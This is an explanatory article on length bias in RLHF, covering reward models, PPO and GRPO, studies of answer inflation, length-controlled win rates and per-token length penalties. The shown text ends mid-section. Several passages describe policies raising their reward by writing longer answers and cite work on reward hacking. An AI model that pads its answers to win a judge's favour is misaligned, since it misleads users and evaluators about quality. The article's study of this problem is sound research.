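# Length penalties and length-balanced preference data in RLHF training

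## How RLHF makes answers longer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer when comparing two answers. Models usually write longer answers after this training. Some of the extra text is useful, but some appears because the score that training maximizes rises with length whether or not the added text helps anyone, a fault that researchers call length bias. They counter it mainly by lowering the reward as answers get longer, by choosing preference data in which the longer answer has no systematic advantage, or by limiting the length of the outputs the model learns from.

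RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition November 2026) places it at the centre of "preference fine-tuning", which developers combine with supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Preferences about length also fall under this stage.

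### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Most later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

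The contractors then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects that number to the choices people make:

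$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of the time, a lead of two points to 88%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as it can, which means minimizing the loss

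$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $D$ the collection of pairs.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on why one answer won. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in some dataset, and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in every pair, including the 40% in which people chose the shorter one. A real reward model detects much more than length, but length is easy to detect, and training strengthens reliance on any feature that helps predict the labels.

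In the last step the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning changes. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\beta=0.04$, a policy that makes some answer 100 times as probable as the SFT model did pays $0.04\times\ln 100$, about 0.18 points of reward, for that answer. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate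 only on text close to what the SFT model writes, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single kind of high-scoring answer. The penalty puts a price on unfamiliar text. It puts none on long text as such.

PPO updates the model based on each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score. A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes one by one), and a negative advantage lowers it. PPO also clips each update so that one batch of answers cannot move the policy very far.

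Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm, does not use the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt. To calculate each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. A fixed model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If longer answers tend to score higher, best-of-n returns longer answers than the fixed model generates on average, but only ones that model could already generate.

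### The 2023 diagnosis

Several early RLHF papers had reported that outputs grew during training, and mostly treated the growth as a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, which reached its published form in 2024, made it the object of study. They trained Llama-7B, a model of seven billion parameters from Meta, on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, with labels from people.
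- Stack holds 100,000 pairs from the technical forum StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one.
- RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies in which a model wrote both sides, for instance under an instruction to be unhelpful when producing the rejected one.

PPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets. Over 500 held-out prompts per dataset, the mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The 257 figure for Stack is almost certainly too low, because the researchers cut off every answer at about 256 tokens and the trained model reached that limit nearly every time. They note that after PPO, the Stack policy tended to keep writing indefinitely.

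The reward also rose, as expected. To measure how much of the rise came from something other than length, Singhal and colleagues computed the "non-length reward gain". They sorted answers from the SFT and PPO models into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that each bucket held answers of nearly the same length. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's mean reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its total number of answers from both models. Dividing this average by the total reward gain gives the share of the improvement that remains when length is held roughly fixed.

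An invented case with two buckets and 100 answers from each model shows the arithmetic.

| Bucket | SFT answers | SFT mean reward | PPO answers | PPO mean reward | Gain within bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 | 1.0 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The SFT model's mean reward is $0.8\times0.0+0.2\times1.0=0.20$, and the PPO model's is $0.1\times0.2+0.9\times1.1=1.01$, a gain of 0.81. The short bucket holds 90 answers and the long bucket holds 110, so the non-length gain is $(90\times0.2+110\times0.1)/200=0.145$, or 18% of the total. The other 82% comes from the policy moving most of its answers into the long bucket, where the SFT model's answers already scored a full point higher on average.

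In the real runs the shares ranged from almost nothing to about half.

| Dataset | Mean tokens, SFT → PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT rests on few comparisons, because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held outputs from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the two models closer together. The share of the gain not associated with length was then 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack. The order of the datasets stayed the same, and most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD was still associated with length. Stack's higher share may be partly due to the length limit, since its SFT answers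 were already near it and the policy had little room to earn reward by making them longer. The researchers add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

An answer that moves from the short bucket to the long one counts as a length gain whether it now covers a point it used to leave out or only repeats itself. A low share therefore means that the reward rose together with length, but it does not show whether the extra tokens helped readers.

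Singhal and colleagues then took the reward model away altogether and ran PPO on a score computed from length alone:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The score peaks at 1 when the answer has exactly the target length $L$ and falls equally for shorter and longer answers. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, answers of 100 and 212 tokens both score 0.64. The targets for Stack and RLCD were 250 and 120. An answer's content does not affect its score, so the only other force on the policy is the KL penalty that keeps it near the SFT model.

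In head-to-head comparisons against the SFT model, the policy trained on length alone won 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models rather than people judged the answers, through AlpacaFarm, which puts each pair to a panel of 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI models of the time. Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves lean towards longer text.

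The judges in this experiment did not simply prefer longer answers, though. As a baseline, the researchers used best-of-n sampling with length as the score, keeping the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD the baseline answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the policy's averaged 98 and won 64%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training made answers longer still on both datasets and lowered the win rates to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers guess that the penalty rules out filler such as repetition, which is improbable under the SFT model, and so leaves the policy to lengthen its answers by describing more. If so, a length reward with a KL penalty indirectly rewards detail.

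In the length-only experiment, training with a reward formula based only on length produced a win rate of about 58% over the SFT model on all three datasets, about the same as training with a learned reward model. The result is therefore more informative about the evaluation than about the policy, since a 58% win rate can't by itself show that a reward model has learned what people value.

A learned reward can track length closely even when the length imbalance in the preference data is modest. The longer answer is the chosen one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues correlated reward with length across eight answers to the same prompt. The average correlation was highest on WebGPT (0.72), which has the smallest imbalance, followed by RLCD (0.67) and Stack (0.55).

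"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" traces this bias by tracking reward models over five epochs of training and recording, for every pair, the margin by which the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the margin stayed close to zero throughout, so the model learned little from them. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was the chosen one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. On this account, the bias comes from a minority of easy pairs that can be decided by length, in a dataset where the model can detect little else. The WebGPT reward model agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of held-out pairs.

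Two side experiments suggest that the added length comes from the reward rather than from PPO. In one, a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because refusals are short and harmless, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. In the other, direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or PPO, still lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 to 164 tokens and Stack answers from 203 to 248. Shen and colleagues had also found that scores rose with length when they scored 4,000 outputs of an SFT model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. Singhal and colleagues tried length penalties, balanced data and omitting long outputs, but none of these remedies worked on all three datasets.

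### Training runs in 2026

RLHF still makes answers longer with newer, stronger models than Llama-7B and better reward models, at least when training prompts are open-ended. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with ordinary GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model near the top of public rankings. After 400 training steps, the mean length of their answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of demanding prompts judged by a model, had roughly doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for Qwen3-8B and from 1,139 to 2,374 for Qwen3-4B.

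The judged quality of these answers depends on how the benchmark treats length. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard-Auto without correcting for length, and scores rose from 77.2 to 90.6 for the 8B model and from 66.6 to 85.8 for the 4B model. AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge, reports a length-controlled win rate that estimates the result if both answers were equally long. On that measure, the 8B model rose only from 50.2 to 53.5, and the 4B model fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, the 4B result suggests that some of the added text was not worth having, particularly since Li and colleagues held the 8B model to 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto by scaling down the reward for long answers.

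*Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewards for reasoning, analyses how GRPO turns such a reward into longer answers. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the net push towards length in a group is the sum of each answer's advantage times its length. For example, if four answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens get rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, their advantages are about −0.73, −1.10, 0.37 and 1.46. The sum is about +201, so the update favours longer answers. If the order of the rewards were reversed, the sum would be negative. For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, *Cliff* shows that the push is positive only when the correct answers in the group are longer than the incorrect ones. With the graded scores of a reward model, the sum has the same sign as the covariance between reward and length, so a correlation like the 0.72 on WebGPT pushes towards longer answers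 step after step.

Some of the growth may come from the loss function rather than the reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes these two causes and gives GRPO as an example of a loss function with a built-in length preference. This seems to conflict with the conclusion in *Cliff* that GRPO only amplifies a correlation already present in the samples. Implementations of GRPO differ in whether they divide an answer's loss by its length, so the two analyses may concern different versions.

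Answer length depends on the training prompts as well as the algorithm. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and the same Skywork reward model, changing only the source of the prompts. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, the base model's median answer was 668 tokens. The median fell to 400 after training on maths problems and to 528 after training on mostly scientific questions from the web, but rose to 729 after training on chat prompts. On a set of maths problems, every trained model stayed within about 90 tokens of the base model's 466.

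Yin and colleagues also show that mean length can be misleading. On Arena-Hard, the median answer was 613 tokens for the base model, 970 for the model trained on chat prompts, and 734 for one trained on maths with an automatic checker. Yet the chat-trained model's mean was lower than the base model's, at 1,062 tokens against 1,444, because a quarter of the base model's answers ran to the 4,096-token limit. When the benchmark discounted length and formatting, the chat-trained model's win rate fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 77.0%, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge.

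Answers also grow longer when a language model grades them directly, in place of a reward model trained on preference pairs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward comes from a checklist of criteria, mean length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. This is a correlation, but it suggests how a checklist made up mostly of things to include would favour long answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) records growth from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, in runs without an effective KL penalty. It does not try to separate useful elaboration from padding. In one run from the same study, answers shrank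 from 808 tokens to about one.

Not all reward models now favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on school maths problems, where a solution can be padded without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, they checked whether the model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, first with a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average) and then with a padded version of it (477 words). Length made a statistically significant difference in all five models. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa language model, showed the classic bias towards length, performing at chance with ordinary-length answers and far better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and more often scored a short wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal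 to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

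## Telling a better answer from a longer one

Length bias is harder to isolate on most prompts than on school maths. When a judge prefers the longer of two answers, the extra text may contain something the reader wanted, such as a missing step or a warning. The prompt may also have called for detail, so that a short answer fails the task however accurate it is. Or the judge may be treating length as a sign of effort or knowledge, without weighing what the added sentences contribute. Only this last case is length bias. A correction that lowers the reward for every long answer also penalizes detail that people asked for.

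Whether extra length improves an answer depends on the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough. A judge that prefers a version with two paragraphs on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne is probably responding to length, though a curious reader might enjoy the history. If a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old can follow, including the formula for how scattering depends on wavelength makes the answer worse, even though the formula is accurate and informative. If a user asks for step-by-step instructions for replacing a bicycle's inner tube, leaving out the step of taking off the wheel makes the answer shorter but worse. One method of balancing preference data therefore starts by sorting prompts into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones.

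*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive, a question that takes a word or a sentence to answer. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose a rambling answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one, while people chose the shorter one.

### Padding an answer and cutting it short

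People sometimes take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

When people compare two versions of the same answer side by side, they often prefer the shorter one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to be longer, and then shortened the longer version. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three paid annotators judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared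 with 60.1% for reward models.

This gap is some of the clearest evidence that reward models give length more weight than people do, but it has two weaknesses. First, length is hard to change without also changing content. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also adds details, including a figure of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. Second, the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement score on length was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features in the study, on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six.

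Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on both padded and truncated answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik mechanically cut one answer short, so the longer one was more complete. For the expanded pairs, the bias score (the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one) was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

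On the truncated pairs, each of the five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. But a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%, so this is weak evidence that Llama and the two Gemini models can tell a better answer from a longer one. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which gave no credit for padding.

### Stratifying by length

Evaluators can't rewrite every answer in a benchmark to the same length, so they mostly adjust the comparison instead. The simplest way is to group comparisons by relative length and compute a win rate within each group, much as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards. Suppose a model wins 70% of the 160 comparisons where its answer is longer and 40% of the 40 where its answer is shorter. Its raw win rate is 64%, but weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 55%.

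Grouping answer pairs by relative length works badly when one model nearly always writes more, because one of the groups is tiny. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, compared a fine-tuned model with a similar model whose answers were about as long. One model judge preferred the fine-tuned model on 58.8% of all pairs and on 56.9% of pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other. With a second judge, the figures were 52.8% and 48.1%, which changes the winner, though differences this small could be noise. Four other fine-tuned models typically wrote between 2.4 and 3.9 times as much as the models they came from, so each comparison had only 6 to 50 questions with answers of similar length, too few to tell which model was better.

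### A regression with a length term

A regression uses all the comparisons and estimates how much length contributed. This is the approach of Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo serves as the baseline, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer from the tested model with the baseline's. The regression predicts the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ from three terms:

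$$P(m\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_m)-\mathrm{len}(y_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences between them. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less. The number $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. After fitting, the evaluators set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

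If a model has a fitted quality term of 0.1 and a length term of 0.3, its predicted raw win rate, ignoring the instruction term, is $\sigma(0.1+0.3)=\sigma(0.4)$, about 60%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(0.1)$, about 52.5%, so the model's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. With a coefficient $\phi$ of 0.39, the length term is about 0.3 when the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and only about 0.38 when they are two standard deviations longer.

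Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Across these instructions, the baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The researchers also checked whether the corrected scores ranked models more like Chatbot Arena, where people vote, and tried to cheat each metric by truncating GPT-4's bad answers to a few characters.

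| Metric | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation under concise and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled (regression) | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized (divided by a function of length) | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced (average of two strata) | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Truncating a model's bad answers inflates its corrected score because those answers are then all short, and the correction attributes their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues reduce this effect by penalizing large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first. After the correction, open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been gaining wins through longer answers.

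Length-controlled win rates do not fully correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length limits given to a version of Llama-3-8B trained to obey them, and reported length-controlled win rates from 23% to 29% for that one model. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to write less has to leave something out.

### Human preferences with length held fixed

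OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had applied a similar regression to human judgements four years earlier. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and hired labelers compared the models' summaries with those the original posters had written. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose posters had written summaries of 24–48 tokens, but the models still learned to write longer summaries than the posters had.

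"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used a regression to predict labelers' choices from which two policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the RLHF models' summaries over the Reddit posters' own by about 5%, but labelers would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF model and the model trained only on example summaries. The RLHF model was also ahead at every length plotted.

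Length therefore accounted for less than half of people's preference for these summaries, but the summaries varied little in length. Its share could be quite different for answers that can double or triple in length, and it was much larger in the same paper's comparison on news articles. Labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the news sites' own highlights, but the three sentences were also about 50% longer. After the scores were adjusted for length, the three sentences averaged 5.68, so most of their lead disappeared.

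Stiennon and colleagues also measured length bias in their reward model and found that it missed some improvements that made a summary shorter. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries and had other labelers compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edited version was longer, people preferred it 88.6% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model 89.2%. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76.2% of the time and the reward model only 66.0%.

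*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human feedback with training on feedback from a model, adjusts its human win rates in the same way. It cautions that the method is only as good as the regression's estimate of how length affects preference. Another option is to change the labelers' instructions. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers told labelers to think of each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality.

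### Reference answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference of similar length, so they don't have to estimate the effect of length. For their benchmark AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. A 283-word answer, for example, is compared with the 200–400-word reference. Ordinary AlpacaEval would compare it with the instruction's one fixed reference, and those references average 364 words.

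They used both benchmarks to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization. GPT-4 was the judge.

| Model size | Mean length before → after | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched references | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 points | 3.20 points | 68% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 points | 5.10 points | 79% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 points | 6.96 points | 84% |

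Most of the gain from preference training remained against the matched references at every model size. The share that remained depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or odds, because all these win rates are low and the models started higher against the matched references. The 7B model's odds of winning rose 2.4-fold against the fixed references and 1.6-fold against the matched ones. The 70B model's odds rose 2.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Length accounts for more of the improvement when it is measured in odds than in percentage points.

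Matching by length is imprecise because the bands are wide enough that a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length can change its quality. In their data, GPT-4's 800–1,000-word references beat the original AlpacaEval answers 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.2% for its 600–800-word references, so a very long answer may be compared with a weaker reference.

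Hu and colleagues argue that comparing answers with references of similar length works better than correcting for length afterwards, citing judgements from 25 people working in the tech industry. These people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the standard references only 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. This comparison is unfair to the regression behind the length-controlled rate, which estimates preferences at equal length, because the people were comparing answers of unequal length. A better benchmark is how they voted when the references matched the answers in length. They then chose the concise answers 29.6% of the time, which is much closer to 35.2%. When GPT-4 was prompted for rich, relevant and logical detail, people preferred its answers to length-matched references 58.9% of the time, but the length-controlled rate was only 49.4%. In that case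 the regression does seem to have overcorrected for length.

### Content that needs room

That last result points to the main objection to length control, that it also removes credit for content that takes more words. Complete instructions, for example, are longer than incomplete ones. If thorough answers are usually long, the regression assigns part of the value of thoroughness to its length term and then discards it. Hu and colleagues found that the information in GPT-4's answers, measured by entropy, rose with word count, and they conclude that length affects win rates mainly by adding information. Length can be a real clue to quality, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, allow for cases in which it is not a spurious feature.

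In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred answers that the researchers had built to be better, but those answers also tended to be longer. The researchers then regenerated the worse answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and returning annotators judged 300 matched comparisons. About 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. For example, if annotators had originally chosen the better answer 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above an even split would be associated with length. *JudgmentBench* does not call this bias, because length and quality may belong together in such answers.

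A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would be preferred if both answers were the same length, which is narrower than measuring which answer is more useful. In an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, the baseline model gained 14 points of raw win rate, without any retraining, from a single instruction to write in detail. A similar raw gain after RLHF is therefore poor evidence that training taught the model anything beyond writing more, and the controlled rate helps rule out greater length as the explanation. Dubois and colleagues present the equal-length comparison as an assumption, not as a claim that length is worthless.

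Supporters of the correction can also point to the better match with Chatbot Arena, since a correction that mostly removed content people value should have made the ranking worse. This evidence is modest because the correlation was already 0.94, the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and presentation also sways Arena voters. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that the ranking changed when they controlled human votes for length and formatting.

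The reply is convincing for comparing two training methods, but much less so for deciding how long answers should be. If answers grow while the length-controlled rate falls, padding is a likely explanation. If a raw gain disappears once length is controlled for, the added text may have been padding or may have been what people wanted, and someone has to read it to find out. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no well-defined expected length, and adds a limit to the prompt so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

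### Model judges and people

Most tests of length corrections use model judges, so it matters whether the judges' length preferences match people's. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that model judges often agree with people overall but can differ on length, and that how much they differ depends heavily on the task. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

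In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that produced a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. They collected no human labels, so they can't rule out that human readers share some of this preference, as Stiennon's labelers did.

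Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts, and found almost no relation between length and verdict. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.011, compared with about 0.25 in the study of summaries. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. Llama 3.3-70B, which favored padded answers most strongly in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001 on MT-Bench. The difference probably comes from the pairs and the instructions. Summaries of the same article are near-paraphrases, and padded answers differ from the originals in little but length, so a judge has little else to compare. MT-Bench answers differ in substance, and Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions.

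Studies that compare model judges with people find smaller or less consistent effects of length. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software code, model scores rose slightly relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. The models scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, and answers of 100–300 words 1.16 points lower. In *DSArena* (2026), where the answers are whole data-analysis reports, three model judges agreed with human votes on 66–67% of 500 comparisons. Length in pages was a clear source of disagreement, but people did not favour longer reports on every measure of size.

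## Length penalties added to the reward

Correcting a win rate for length changes how a model ranks, but not how much it writes. To change that, developers have to alter the training, and the simplest alteration is to lower the reward as an answer gets longer. An additive length penalty does this by subtraction:

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-p\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p$ is a length penalty that never decreases as the answer gets longer. Training maximizes $R'$ instead of $R$ and still applies the KL penalty. The reward model and the preference data do not change.

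### Setting the charge

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token, $p=\alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$. With $\alpha=0.001$, an answer of 500 tokens loses 0.5 points and one of 300 tokens loses 0.3, so the longer answer has to score 0.2 points higher before the penalty to end up with the same reward. PPO and GRPO both work from relative rewards, so a penalty that is the same for every answer doesn't change which answers training reinforces.

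A threshold penalty, $p=\alpha\max(0,\ \mathrm{len}(y)-T)$, applies only to the tokens beyond $T$. With $T=400$ and the same $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.1 for the 500-token answer and 0 for the 300-token answer. This penalty doesn't push short answers to become even shorter, but it also doesn't stop the policy from padding every answer up to the threshold.

Singhal and colleagues tested a form that ties the price to the spread of the rewards:

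$$R'=R+\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\Big)\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a training batch, not the logistic function, and $N$ is a reference length. An answer of $N$ tokens keeps its score, while shorter answers gain and longer ones lose. The formula expands to $R+\sigma-\frac{\sigma}{N}\mathrm{len}(y)$, a constant bonus plus a penalty of $\sigma/N$ per token. Using $\sigma$ makes sense because reward models score on different scales. A penalty of 0.4 is severe if the scores in a batch differ by about 0.5, and trivial if they differ by 20.

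Suppose $N=300$ and $\sigma=0.8$. Each additional token then lowers the reward by $0.8/300$, or about 0.0027 points. A 300-token answer keeps its score, while a 450-token answer to the same prompt loses 0.4, so the longer answer needs a score 0.4 higher to tie. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.4 corresponds to winning 60% of comparisons, so training favours the longer answer only if the reward model gives it a higher chance than that of beating the shorter one.

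Singhal and colleagues describe $N$ as a maximum length that PPO should not exceed, but the reward does not change abruptly at $N$. In this example, a 310-token answer loses less than 0.03 points. In their experiments, they set $N$ near the SFT model's mean length, at 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack. In units of $\sigma$, an extra token therefore lowered the reward four times as much on RLCD as on Stack.

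### The price that cancels the push towards length

With GRPO, the net push towards longer answers has the same sign as the covariance between reward and length. A per-token charge changes that covariance in a simple way:

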